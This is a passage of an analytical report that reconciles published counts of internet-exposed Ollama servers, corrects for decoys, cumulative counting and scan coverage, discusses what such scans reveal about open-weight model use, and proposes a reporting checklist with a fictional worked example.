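Shodan may have indexed few Ollama servers at the time. Durumeric and colleagues found that it held only 10% of live services outside the 100 busiest ports, and 10% of Censys's 10,600 would be 1,060. Or Cisco may have retrieved only some of Shodan's results, since it doesn't say whether its tool reached the end of them. The tool found over 1,000 servers in the first ten minutes. That pace depended on how quickly it worked through servers already in Shodan's index, though Cisco presents it as a sign of how widespread the exposure is.

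Some of the 1,139 servers may not have been Ollama. Cisco reports that a significant proportion sent a header naming Uvicorn, a Python web server, and treats this as further evidence of Ollama. But Ollama is written in Go and doesn't use Uvicorn. Those replies more likely came from a relay in front of Ollama or from an imitation of it. This might also help explain why only 214 servers answered Cisco's test question.

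### Converting a cumulative count to a daily one

SentinelLABS counted every host that appeared at least once in 293 days, so its total is bound to exceed a one-day count. The two are linked through host-days, the sum of the days on which each host was present. That sum equals the number of different hosts times the mean number of days each was present. It also equals the average number of hosts per day times the number of days in the study. Therefore

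average hosts per day = different hosts × mean days present ÷ days in the study.

Suppose three hosts appear in a four-day study, one on all four days and the others on one day each. That makes six host-days. Each host was present for an average of two days, and an average of 3 × 2 ÷ 4 = 1.5 hosts were present each day.

Rearranging the formula gives the mean number of days present that would reconcile Censys with SentinelLABS:

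21,100 × 293 ÷ 175,108 ≈ 35 days without the decoy filter

10,600 × 293 ÷ 175,108 ≈ 18 days with it.

Either estimate is plausible for a mix of many short-lived hosts and a few persistent ones. The calculation assumes that Censys's count from one day in September was typical of the whole period and that both studies treated decoys the same way. SentinelLABS doesn't describe filtering out decoys, so the unfiltered count is the closer match and 35 days is the better estimate.

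SentinelLABS probably left suspected decoys in its data. Its 7.23 million observations come to about 24,700 a day, which is also the average number of hosts per day if each host produced at most one observation a day. That is 17% above Censys's unfiltered count but more than double its filtered count, which excludes suspected decoys. The filtered count would still fit if hosts averaged a little over two observations a day.

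If the SentinelLABS data did include the decoys, many of them must be in the persistent core. Censys's rule removed about half of the hosts it had found. If hosts of that kind also produced half of the SentinelLABS observations, at least 26% of all observations would have to come from suspected decoys inside the core, because hosts outside it produced only 24%. That is about a third of the core's 76%. The core of 23,000 hosts would then be a poor estimate of how many dependable servers a stranger could find.

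A cumulative count also grows for as long as the study runs. If SentinelLABS had found 21,100 hosts on the first day, it would have needed about 530 new ones a day to reach 175,108 in 293 days. Another 293 days at that rate would bring the total to about 330,000, even if the number online on any given day never rose. Some of the hosts counted as new would be machines already counted at a different address.

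### LeakIX and Rapid7

LeakIX says it sees 12,269 servers "right now" but doesn't say how long it keeps counting a server after its last reply. The figure is close to a snapshot if LeakIX drops servers after one day, but it would include many that had already gone offline if LeakIX keeps them for several weeks.

Rapid7's count nine months later was 37% lower, which looks like a decline. The countries that both LeakIX and Cornelißen list make this doubtful.

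| Country | LeakIX, February 2026 | Rapid7, November 2026 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 1,364 | 1,306 | −4% |
| China | 1,712 | 1,130 | −34% |
| United States | 1,829 | 1,097 | −40% |
| All countries | 12,269 | 7,675 | −37% |

If owners had been closing their servers everywhere, the German figure should have fallen too. Differences in method could more easily explain this uneven pattern. Rapid7 recommended removing decoys and may have done so itself. That would probably lower the US figure most, because Censys suspected that there were many decoys on Amazon's network. Packet loss on routes into China could explain part of the Chinese difference.

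Rapid7's total may also be lower because its scan covered less. If it scanned only port 11434 from one location, it would have found about 72% of reachable servers by the earlier estimate, and 72% of Censys's 10,600 is about 7,600.

### Six counts on one scale

These corrections convert six of the counts into the approximate number of genuine servers online at one time. "Halve" means multiplying another source's count by Censys's ratio of 10,600 to 21,100.

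| Starting figure | Adjustment | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hou and colleagues, 22,831 services | Halve for decoys | 11,500 |
| SentinelLABS, 24,700 observations a day | Halve for decoys | 12,400 |
| Censys, 21,100 hosts | Censys's own filter | 10,600 |
| LeakIX, 12,269 instances | None | 12,300 |
| insecurestack, 25,000 entries | Keep 68% as live, then halve | 8,500 |
| Rapid7, 7,675 servers | Divide by 0.72 for coverage | 10,700 |

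The adjusted counts agree more closely than the evidence justifies. Each adjustment comes from a different study, and choosing among several makes it easy to arrive at similar numbers. The replies Hou and colleagues counted may already exclude some decoys, and Rapid7's servers may include some. Halving the Rapid7 figure as well would give about 5,300. All six counts could describe populations of around 10,000 servers, but that isn't enough to conclude that the number stayed at that level from 2025 to late 2026.

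### Counts of mixed AI software

Some widely quoted totals don't belong in this comparison because they cover more than Ollama. One is Mysterium VPN's 36,769 endpoints, which Paganini reported in September 2026. The figure is higher than most one-day counts of Ollama, but the difference doesn't show whether those counts missed servers.

The largest mixed count comes from Censys' *state of the internet 2026 preview* (2026), which found over 294,000 IP addresses exposing at least one of 43 AI tools in July 2026, up 61% from about 183,000 in October 2025. Hinton reported another Censys total of 267,915 servers for July 2026. The two totals differ by about 26,000, so even one company's figures for the same month depend on which software it includes and how it counts.

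The 61% rise can't be applied to Ollama either. Censys says that Langflow, a workflow builder and one of the 43 tools, grew by 169% over the same period, so others must have grown much more slowly or shrunk. The rise in the total also reflects real growth only if Censys could already detect all 43 tools in October. Any tools it learned to detect later would raise the July figure even if the number of servers online hadn't changed.

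### The 300,000 figure

Cyera's advisory of 5 May 2026 says that about 300,000 Ollama servers are "currently exposed on the public internet" but gives no source, search query or measurement date. Cyera's technical report more cautiously describes a flaw as "potentially impacting 300,000 servers globally". The advisory also wrongly says that Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default.

Two other measurements make it very unlikely that 300,000 Ollama servers were online at one time. On 11 May, six days after the advisory, longform.social (2026) compared Shodan with Censys and estimated that there were about 25,000 to 30,000 exposed Ollama deployments. Hinton's mixed Censys total from July leaves about 154,000 servers for all other AI software after excluding those that ran n8n. Some servers may run both n8n and Ollama, but far too few to make up the difference.

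Two guesses could explain Cyera's figure of 300,000. It may have come from an index with many old entries. If only 14.7% of those entries responded, as in Hou and colleagues' probe of FOFA, there would be about 44,000 live servers, before any correction for decoys. The figure could also be a cumulative count, which would reach 300,000 after about 18 months at the rate of new hosts calculated above.

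Even an accurate count of exposed servers would overstate how many had the flaw, which, Cornelißen notes, affects only versions before 0.17.1. Cyera nevertheless treats all 300,000 servers as exploitable. LeakIX found that roughly 1,000 of its 12,269 servers (8%) ran versions vulnerable to an older flaw, Probllama. The share would be higher for a newly announced flaw, because fewer owners would have updated.

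### Estimating what two scans both missed

The overlap between two scans gives a rough estimate of the total number of servers, including those neither scan found. Suppose one scan finds 10,000 hosts, another finds 8,000, and 6,000 appear in both. The second scan found 60% of the hosts in the first. If it also found 60% of all hosts, the total is 8,000 ÷ 0.60, or about 13,300. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by marking some animals and checking how many turn up in a second catch.

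Chapman's formula is a version of this calculation that corrects a small bias. If the scans find n₁ and n₂ hosts and share m of them, the estimated total is

N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1.

For the example, this gives

10,001 × 8,001 ÷ 6,001 − 1 ≈ 13,300.

The two scans found 12,000 different hosts between them, and both missed an estimated 1,300. The 95% margin of error is about 110 hosts, but it accounts only for chance. The formula also assumes the scans are independent, meaning that a host found by the first is no more likely than any other to be found by the second.

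Real scans usually break this assumption because they tend to miss the same servers. Suppose there are 16,000 servers, 12,000 of them on the default port, and two scans cover only that port. If each scan independently finds 90% of the servers there, each finds 10,800, and 9,720 appear in both. The formula then gives a total of 12,000, which is correct for the default port but 25% below the true total. The estimate would omit servers reachable only by domain name in the same way.

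Address changes, by contrast, raise the estimate, because a server that moves between the scans looks like two hosts, each found only once. If 300 of the 6,000 shared hosts had changed address, the overlap would fall to 5,700 and the estimate would rise to about 14,000. Servers that start or stop between the scans also reduce the overlap, as do decoys that only one study removes.

The scans should therefore run on the same day, count the same unit and apply the same decoy filter. Scanners that work differently, such as a direct scan and an index covering many ports, are less likely to miss the same servers. A comparison of two engines, like longform.social's, could supply the figures if it also recorded how many live hosts appeared in both. The published totals alone aren't enough for this method because they don't show how many servers the scans have in common.

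### Disagreements that remain

Two of the totals remain unexplained after the conversions. Cyera's 300,000 can't be a count of live servers if the Shodan and Censys figures are roughly right. Cisco's 1,139 is far too low for a worldwide total in September 2025.

Whether to use Censys's count of 21,100 or 10,600 depends on which hosts are treated as decoys. That is disputed, and the dispute affects every study that doesn't filter decoys out.

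The German counts also differ. insecurestack found 3,550 servers in Germany in April 2026, while LeakIX had found 1,364 two months earlier and Rapid7 found 1,306 in November. If only 68% of insecurestack's Shodan entries were live, that would still leave about 2,400. Decoys could explain the remaining difference, but Censys's service counts showed no sign of them at the German company Hetzner, so there is little direct evidence for this.

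### Why the counts don't show a trend

The boldest growth claim comes from insecurestack, which compares Cisco's count of 1,139 with its own count of 25,000 seven months later and calls this a 22-fold increase. It acknowledges that Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama, but argues that this can't explain such a large rise.

However, Cisco searched only port 11434, whereas insecurestack used Shodan's product label, which can match any port. More importantly, Censys had already found 21,100 hosts in September 2025, so most of the supposedly new servers could have been online when Cisco ran its search. The rise from 21,100 to 25,000 is only 18%, and even that compares a live scan with an index that includes old entries.

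Other pairs of studies give different trends. The server count doubles in two months between LeakIX and insecurestack, but falls by 97% in six months between Cyera and Rapid7.

SentinelLABS says the host population grew during its study but gives no daily or monthly totals. The cumulative number of hosts can only rise, so it can't show whether more servers were online at the end than at the beginning. The average daily host count for each month would show this, and SentinelLABS should be able to calculate it from its existing data.

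Measuring a trend requires repeating the same search with the same ports, locations and filters. insecurestack plans to repeat its Shodan search every quarter, which would be more informative than the comparison with Cisco's count. Even then, a change in how Shodan recognises Ollama could look like a change in the number of servers, so the quarterly counts would need to be checked against a direct scan.

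## What exposed servers say about open-weight use as a whole

Several published counts are consistent with about 10,000 genuine Ollama servers being reachable at any one time. These servers are not a random sample of the machines that run open-weight models. Someone had to open each one to the internet, on purpose or by accident, and people who do that may use different software, hardware and models from people who don't.

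### Exposure as a selection process

If a scan finds n exposed servers of some kind, and a share e of all installations of that kind is exposed, the number of installations is

N = n ÷ e.

Suppose a scan finds 9,000 servers running a desktop tool and 1,000 running a production engine, the kind of software companies use to serve models to many users. If 2% of desktop installations and 0.2% of production installations are exposed, then there are

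9,000 ÷ 0.02 = 450,000 desktop installations and

1,000 ÷ 0.002 = 500,000 production installations.

A 90:10 split among exposed servers becomes 47:53 among all installations if the first group is exposed at ten times the rate of the second, which reverses the ranking. For a given split among exposed servers, the split among installations depends only on the ratio between the two exposure rates. With rates of 0.1% and 0.01%, for example, 9,000 and 1,000 exposed servers would imply 9 million and 10 million installations, a split of 47:53.

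A model family's share of exposed servers can differ from its share of all installations. If beginners expose their servers more often than professionals do, and beginners' guides tend to recommend Llama, then Llama will be overrepresented among exposed servers. When two families have similar counts, even a small difference in exposure rates can put the less widely installed one first.

No published study seems to have measured these rates. For Ollama, dividing 10,000 servers by the 10 million monthly developers that Morgan reports gives one exposed server per thousand developers. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because a developer may have several installations or use only Ollama's cloud models. The figure also averages over laptops and rented servers, whose rates probably differ a lot. There is no similar figure for vLLM or llama.cpp.

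A researcher could measure the rates by recruiting a random sample of owners and, with their consent, testing each installation from outside. The sample size needed to estimate a rate e within a relative margin r is

n = (1.96 ÷ r)² × (1 − e) ÷ e.

To estimate the rate to within a quarter of its true value, the researcher would need to sample about 3,000 installations if the rate is 2%, and about 31,000 if it is 0.2%. For comparison, 1,411 developers answered a question about the challenges of open models in the survey behind Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). At a rate of 0.2%, a sample of 1,411 installations would include about three exposed servers.

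### Who is missing

Laptops and office desktops are probably the largest group missing from internet scans by number of installations. Morgan says that 85% of Fortune 500 companies have Ollama installed on desktops, a figure that includes any company with at least one such desktop. A company firewall would normally block outside connections to these machines.

Many companies also send their AI requests through a gateway, which checks who sent each request, records it and forwards it to a model. Databricks, a data and AI company, runs one for thousands of enterprises. A scan can't count the models behind such a gateway.

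Commercial hosts run open-weight models in data centres and sell access to them. Their customers need an account, so a scan for servers without a login would miss even the largest host. Many of these hosts sell through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), the number of providers on the platform, including those with closed models, rose from 78 to 131 in a year.

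A model can run inside a phone app without any server for a scanner to find. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is on the phone.

### Servers, requests and people

A scan counts each server as one host, however much it is used. The blog post *The Term "Local LLM" Bundles Two Markets into One* describes a home machine with two consumer graphics cards that processes about 224 million input tokens a day, most of them repeated text that it has already cached. If 10,000 exposed servers each processed that many, they would total 2.24 trillion tokens a day. OpenRouter, a single routing service, handled 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November 2026, or about 36 trillion a day, so the exposed servers' total would equal about 6% of its traffic. The real figure must be far lower, since few exposed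 servers are likely to be that busy.

A server count doesn't measure people either. One server may serve a whole office, one person may run three, and a decoy has no real users. Some people also use AI far more than others. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) cites a 281-fold gap in AI spending between the median enterprise user and the user at the 99th percentile.

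Even counting requests and counting tokens can give different results. In November, accounts that behaved like automated agents sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but made 21% of its requests, because agents resend long files and instructions at every step.

### How much AI use is open-weight

Other sources measure use more directly, but each covers a selected group. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports on the gateway of Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) covers businesses, drawing on a survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers.

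| Source | Date | Measure | Open-weight share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenRouter | Late November 2026 | Tokens on its platform | 78% |
| OpenRouter | 2026 | Spending on its platform | Just over 25% |
| Kitson | August 2026 | Tokens on Vercel's gateway | 56% |
| Blake | November 2026 | Tokens on Databricks' gateway | 31% |
| Menlo Ventures | September 2026 | Business usage | 19% |
| Menlo Ventures | September 2026 | Business spending on models | 4% |
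| Mozilla | 2026 | Developers who use open models | 79% |

OpenRouter's 78% is probably too high for AI use in general. Its customers can switch models easily, while a company with a direct contract with OpenAI or Anthropic has less reason to use OpenRouter. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), but found its users and models too limited and its figures skewed towards models that have no API elsewhere.

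The two business estimates are closer than they look. Databricks' share rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, and a straight line between those points gives 19% in September, the same as Menlo's figure. The match could be a coincidence, since use probably didn't grow in a straight line. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which sells closed models.

Mozilla's 79% is a share of developers, not of usage, so a developer who tried an open model once may count as much as one who uses it all day. In the same survey, 71% used closed models and half used both. Developers who used only open models, only closed models or both add up to 100%, so the percentages apparently exclude those who used neither. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

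Morgan says Ollama's users process trillions of tokens a day, but he doesn't separate local models from cloud ones or explain how the company counts the tokens. Since Ollama says it doesn't see local prompts, the local portion of that figure may be an estimate.

Routing services and gateways also miss most use of small models. OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post from the company Mozilla.ai, objects that people often run such models on their own hardware, through programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp, where OpenRouter can't observe them. Mozilla.ai promotes a product for tracking local use, and the post gives no figures for the amount of local use. But the objection is sound, and the scans support it. The most common models on exposed servers have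 8 to 14 billion parameters, and smaller ones are nearly as common.

### Which models people use

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, publishes download counts that cover some of this local use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models there and found that those under 10 billion parameters received about 75% of downloads. The report defines a download as any request for a model's files, so automated tests inflate the counts, especially for small models. The counts can also understate use, because a company may download a model once and run it on a thousand machines, and installs from Ollama's own library aren't included.

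Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal logs to reduce the first problem. They counted one download per user per day and, for many results, only downloads of models less than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching old models that nobody uses. Among models published in the year to August 2025, DeepSeek's account had 9.6% of downloads and Qwen's had 4.6%. Lambert and Brand, however, found Qwen far ahead of DeepSeek. The two studies cover different periods, but they also differ in how they treat small models and copies that other people repackage.

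Download totals are uncertain even for a single model family. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) cites a Hugging Face report for a figure of over 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months. *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (Darth Sahara, 2026) attributes the 3 billion to Alibaba and says Hugging Face's statistics show 2.045 billion for 2026.

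In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied requests to hosted models on AI Ping, a Chinese service that compares providers and routes requests between them. They warn that their sample doesn't give global market shares. 岳 (2026) reports Menlo's breakdown of business spending by model family in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* lists current token volumes.

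| Source | Period | Measure | Leading open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SentinelLABS | 2025 | Exposed Ollama hosts | Llama, Qwen2, Gemma2 |
| Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to March 2026 | Downloads | Qwen (942 million), Llama (476 million) |
| Li and colleagues | October to December 2025 | Hosted requests | DeepSeek-V3/R1 (32%), DeepSeek-V3.2 (25%) |
| 岳 | September 2026 | US business spending on open models | Kimi (61%), DeepSeek (15%), GLM (11%) |
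| OpenRouter | Week to 7 December 2026 | Tokens | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (two versions), GLM 5.3 Flash |

OpenRouter's top ten for that week contains no Llama, Gemma or Qwen model. Some of the difference from the exposed servers is due to timing, since the SentinelLABS scans ended in 2025, but the rankings already differed then. Lambert and Brand report that Meta's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later. Their data include only the ten most-used open models each month, so zero means that no Llama model made that list. Llama led among exposed hosts for most of the same period.

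Model lists on exposed servers would change far more slowly than OpenRouter traffic when people switch models, because an installed model stays on a server until someone deletes it. A developer on OpenRouter can switch models by changing a name in a request, and Tencent's Hy4 flash lost 65% of its OpenRouter tokens in a single week.

Lambert and Brand argue that downloads correlate strongly with the other usage data and show the same trends. The shift from American to Chinese models does appear in both downloads and routing data. Their claim holds less well for individual families, since Llama had the second-most downloads of any family while it was disappearing from OpenRouter's top ten.

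### The monoculture claim

SentinelLABS concludes that exposed hosts are spread widely but run mostly the same models in the same formats, a pattern it calls a "brittle monoculture". As evidence, it cites the stable ranking of model families and how common the Q4_K_M format is. It warns that a flaw in how a common quantized model handles certain tokens could affect a large share of these hosts at once.

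This is a reasonable concern about exposed Ollama servers, but the stable ranking doesn't extend it to open-weight use in general. Counting by observations, hosts or host-days only reweights the same selected hosts. Suppose exposed servers are 0.1% of all installations, and 60% of them have a Llama model, compared with 20% of the rest. The overall share is then

0.001 × 60% + 0.999 × 20% = 20.04%.

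Reweighting the exposed hosts could not reveal the 20%. A ranking also doesn't measure concentration, because a model family can rank first with 60% of hosts or with 12%.

Other evidence shows that use is concentrated. In the sample from Li and colleagues, the top five of 16 model groups received 87.4% of requests. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) reports that seven Chinese developers account for 83% of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter. According to Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, about 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, receive nearly half of the site's downloads.

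Different models lead in different settings, so open-weight use as a whole is probably less concentrated than use in some of these samples. For example, if two settings each made up half of all use, with Llama at 60% in the first and absent from the second, and DeepSeek at 60% in the second and absent from the first, each would have 30% overall. A flaw in one model family would then affect some groups of users badly and others hardly at all.

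The software may be a bigger shared weakness than the models. The two flaws described earlier, Probllama and the one Cyera announced, were both in Ollama, so they could affect a server whichever model family it held. Every host in the SentinelLABS data runs or appears to run Ollama, but that is because SentinelLABS searched for it, so the data can't establish how common Ollama is among all deployments.

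### Accountability and dependence

SentinelLABS also argues that open weights produce a "governance inversion", in which responsibility spreads across thousands of home networks and server rooms while dependence concentrates on a few model families from a small number of labs. The provider of a hosted AI service can monitor its users and cut them off, but a lab can't do this to people running a model they have already downloaded.

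The evidence on responsibility is weaker than SentinelLABS suggests. SentinelLABS calls nearly a fifth of the infrastructure anonymous because it couldn't classify the type of network, but a missing label only means that the database had no category for the network. Public records still show who operates it. Even on a correctly labelled network, an outsider usually can't identify the owner of a home server. SentinelLABS also places 32% of hosts with the largest cloud companies, which can shut down a customer's machine.

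Much open-weight use outside the scans has a clearly responsible operator. Commercial hosts and company gateways have accounts and can block users. The argument applies much better to models that people run on their own machines. These include the laptops that scans miss, whose owners are even harder to find. Nobody seems to know what share of open-weight use happens on people's own machines.

The claim about dependence on labs is stronger, but an installed model keeps working even if its developer closes, so users depend on the lab mainly for new versions and for the choices it made in training. The Open Source Initiative points out that these choices become defaults for everyone downstream when a lab shares neither its data nor its code.

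Users also depend on the people who adapt and repackage models. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups focused on repackaging received over 22% of recent downloads. Hugging Face (2026) says that individuals and groups without a clear geographic base account for about half of all downloads. Many of their models adapt a lab's work, so users still depend on the lab, but an error in a popular conversion could spread even if the lab made no mistake.

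For Ollama servers, Ollama fills much of this middle role. Its library supplies many of the packages, and its default settings and instructions affect how many servers are exposed. Efforts to reduce exposure would probably do better to start with Ollama than with the labs or thousands of unknown owners, although a new release helps only those who install it.

### Conclusions the scans can support

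The selection problem doesn't affect questions that concern only exposed servers. A security team can use LeakIX's finding that about 1,000 servers were still vulnerable to Probllama in February 2026, even though it doesn't apply to laptops. Scans can also show that a practice exists, since a single confirmed server proves that someone has exposed a particular model.

A count of genuine servers also gives a lower bound on the number of installations, though a very loose one. If 10,000 Ollama servers are exposed, at least 10,000 installations exist, but judging by the number of monthly developers, the true total could be a thousand times higher. Decoys are not installations, so counting them could make the bound wrong.

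Repeating a scan with the same method can show whether the number of exposed servers is changing, but not whether use is changing, because the count is the number of installations multiplied by the share that is exposed. If installations doubled while that share halved, the count would stay the same. If Ollama published a safer Docker command, the count could fall while use grew.

Changes in the mix of models are somewhat better evidence about wider use. For example, a new family's share of recently installed models on exposed servers might rise from 5% to 20% in three months. If its adoption had stayed flat, its exposure rate must have risen nearly fivefold relative to other families'. A popular guide with instructions for opening servers to the internet could cause that, but growing adoption among Ollama users would be a more likely explanation for the larger share.

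## What a report of servers, models and uptime should state

The published counts would be much easier to compare if the reports stated a few basic facts, such as whether a total covers one day or ten months. Internet-measurement researchers have general rules for reporting them, but no published standard seems to cover scans of model servers.

### Existing standards

ACM IMC, the main conference on internet measurement, requires authors to declare whether they will share all, some or none of their data and code, and to explain why if they share none. If a paper is accepted, the organisers check that its authors have shared what they promised. Authors must also include an ethics statement and explain their method in the main text rather than in an appendix. Two security conferences, NDSS and IEEE S&P, have committees that review the code and data behind accepted papers.

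These rules help readers obtain a study's materials, but they don't list the details a scan report should include. They also don't apply to company blogs, where most of the Ollama counts appeared.

The closest thing to a checklist comes from research on websites. In *Reproducibility and Replicability of Web Measurement Studies* (2022), Demir, Große-Kampmann and colleagues set out criteria for studies that load web pages automatically. They then measured 4.5 million pages with 24 set-ups and found that even slight differences between set-ups changed the results. According to *Software Testing at the Network Layer* (2026), they had reviewed 117 earlier papers, which met only 41.9% of the criteria. Some 73% didn't specify which pages they had analysed.

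Researchers often leave out dates too. *A Long Way to the Top* (2018) examined 69 papers that relied on published rankings of popular websites. Only two gave both the date the authors downloaded the ranking and the date they took their measurements. A count from a scan engine's index likewise needs the date of the search and the date of the check that the servers still respond.

*The Dagstuhl Beginners Guide to Reproducibility for Experimental Networking Research* (Bajpai, Kellerer and colleagues, 2019) gives broader advice on designing network experiments that others can repeat. The checklist below applies the same principle to model servers.

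### The checklist

**Servers**

| What to state | Misreading it prevents |
| --- | --- |
| Unit (index entries, services or hosts) | Counting one decoy with 49 open ports as 49 servers |
| Start and end dates, and whether the count is a snapshot or cumulative | Treating every server seen in a year as online today |
| Source, full query and date of the search | Treating old index entries as live servers |
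| Ports | Treating the servers on one port as all servers |
| Scan locations and probes per address | Mistaking lost packets or blocking for a difference between countries |
| Requests sent, and what counted as a valid reply | Treating an open port as a model server without a login |
| Every filter, with the count before and after it | Mistaking a stricter decoy filter for a fall in exposure |

**Models**

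| What to state | Misreading it prevents |
| --- | --- |
| Installed, loaded or answering | Treating a model on disk as one in use |
| Identification by digest, name or architecture | Treating every "llama" entry as a model from Meta |
| Treatment of cloud entries | Assuming a small server runs a very large model |
| Treatment of planted entries | Treating strangers' markers as the owner's choices |
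| Denominator (hosts or listed models), and whether it includes empty and missing lists | Comparing percentages that have different bases |

**Uptime**

| What to state | Misreading it prevents |
| --- | --- |
| Number, spacing and time of day of the scans | Treating a server that runs every evening as always on |
| Period used as the denominator | Giving a host that answered once an uptime of 100% |
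| How and when the researchers selected the hosts | Applying the average for the steadiest hosts to all of them |
| Treatment of short gaps and address changes | Treating one home server as dozens of short-lived ones |
| The distribution as well as the mean | Assuming that a 50% average means most servers are up half the time |

The dates matter most for news coverage. TechRadar's *Over 175,000 publicly exposed Ollama AI servers discovered worldwide* reported that around 175,000 Ollama systems "are exposed". That number is the total SentinelLABS counted over 293 days, at least seven times the daily average in the same data. SentinelLABS made the mistake easy, because its summary describes infrastructure "spanning 175,000 hosts worldwide" and gives the length of the study only in the next point.

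Researchers should also lead with the filtered figure. The abstract by Hou and colleagues gives Ollama's 35% response rate, not the 15% that remained after they excluded template replies.

### Sampling error and other errors

A report needs to state its sampling margin separately from the uncertainty about which replies to count. In the same example, removing the template replies moved the result by 20 percentage points, more than six times the sampling margin.

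For each error that the sampling margin doesn't cover, researchers can choose a plausible low and high value and recalculate the result with each. The resulting range is based on judgement and is not a confidence interval, and the report should state the assumptions so that readers can substitute their own. A study that examined every host it found has no sampling error to report, but it still needs this range.

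### A worked report

The following study is fictional. On 5 October 2026, a team searches two scan engines for Ollama on any port. The next day it scans port 11434 from Germany and Canada, with one probe from each. It then requests the version and model list from every candidate, and sends no prompts.

| Step | Count | Unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Index entries that match the query | 60,000 | Entries |
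| After removing duplicates | 48,000 | Services |
| After adding those found only by the direct scan | 50,000 | Services |
| Returned a valid version and model list without a login | 19,000 | Services |
| After grouping by IP address | 15,000 | Hosts |
| After the decoy filter | 9,000 | Hosts |

The decoy filter removes any host that has more than 45 services, returns a success message for a path that doesn't exist, or shares an identical model list, including timestamps, with at least ten others. To check the filter, the team examines 400 random hosts that it kept and 400 that it removed. It judges 92% of the kept hosts and 4% of the removed ones to be genuine, which gives

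9,000 × 0.92 + 6,000 × 0.04 = 8,520 genuine hosts.

The 95% sampling margin is about 270, so the interval runs from 8,250 to 8,790.

For the other errors, the team assumes that its search found between 70% and 95% of the open servers reachable by IPv4 address. It also allows for up to 10% of the hosts it judged genuine being decoys that run real copies of Ollama. The two ends of the range are then

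8,520 × 0.90 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 8,100 and

8,520 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 12,200.

The original estimate is near the bottom of this range because the team thinks it missed more servers than it wrongly included.

**Models.** The 9,000 hosts that passed the filter list 42,000 models between them.

| Entries | Count |
| --- | --- |
| All listed entries | 42,000 |
| Cloud models, reported separately | −6,000 |
| Known markers left by strangers | −5,000 |
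| Extra names for a package already counted on the same host | −3,000 |
| Embedding models, reported separately | −2,000 |
| Local packages that generate text | 26,000 |

After this cleaning, 7,800 hosts have at least one package left. The team finds a model with the Llama architecture on 3,900 hosts, or 43% of the 9,000. Llama models make up 7,800 of the 26,000 packages, or 30%. Only 1,800 hosts (20%) have any model in memory when scanned. The team sent no prompts, so it makes no claim about how many models respond.

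The team read every list, so the 43% has no sampling interval. Based on the hand check, though, about 720 of the 9,000 hosts are decoys. The share among genuine hosts is therefore between 38% if all the decoys list a Llama model, (3,900 − 720) ÷ 8,280, and 47% if none do, 3,900 ÷ 8,280.

To measure uptime, the team picks 1,000 of the 9,000 hosts at random and requests their model lists at a random hour each day for 30 days, from 7 October to 5 November. If a request fails, the team tries again an hour later from its other location. The team divides each host's successful scans by 30, even if the host never answers again.

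| Scans answered | Hosts |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 3 | 250 |
| 4 to 14 | 200 |
| 15 to 26 | 150 |
| 27 to 30 | 400 |

The hosts answered 16,800 of 30,000 scans, a mean uptime of 56% with a sampling margin of about 2.5 points. Few hosts were close to that average, because most were online either nearly always or rarely.

The team doesn't link machines across addresses, so a machine that changes address appears to go offline. On home providers' networks, 120 hosts stopped answering before the study ended, after answering 600 of their 3,600 scans. If all of them had moved to new addresses and never gone offline, mean uptime would be (16,800 + 3,000) ÷ 30,000, or 66%. The sample also contains about 80 decoys. If they answered every scan, leaving them out would lower the mean to (16,800 − 2,400) ÷ 27,600, or 52%. The team therefore gives a range of 52 to 66% to account for these two errors.

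A journalist could safely quote this summary:

> On 6 October 2026, researchers found about 8,500 Ollama servers that answered anyone on the internet without a login, and they estimate the true total at 8,000 to 12,000. They then checked a random sample of server addresses daily for 30 days. Of these addresses, 40% answered at least 27 of the 30 checks, and 25% answered three or fewer.

### A poor headline from the same data

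Someone could take every number in the following headline from the team's own tables:

> 60,000 AI servers left wide open, half of them running Meta's Llama with 98% uptime

The 60,000 is the number of raw index entries, seven times the estimated number of genuine hosts. The entries include duplicates, servers that had gone offline and decoys. "AI servers" is also too broad, because the team searched only for Ollama.

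The "half" in the headline is the 3,900 hosts with a Llama model divided by the 7,800 that still had any local text model after cleaning. In the headline, that share is applied to 60,000 entries, most of which never returned a model list. "Running" is also wrong, because the team counted installed models and four fifths of the hosts had no model loaded in memory. The Llama architecture also includes models from companies other than Meta.

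The 98% is the average for the 400 steadiest hosts, which answered 11,800 of their 12,000 scans, but the headline gives it as the uptime of all the servers. The headline also has no date, so a reader who finds the story a year later will probably assume the servers are still open.

### Sharing data without a target list

In *Ten Years of ZMap*, Durumeric and colleagues recommend checking whether existing data is enough before starting a new scan, and publishing any new data for others to use. Both are good advice for most internet scans, but publishing a list of open model servers would help people abuse them.

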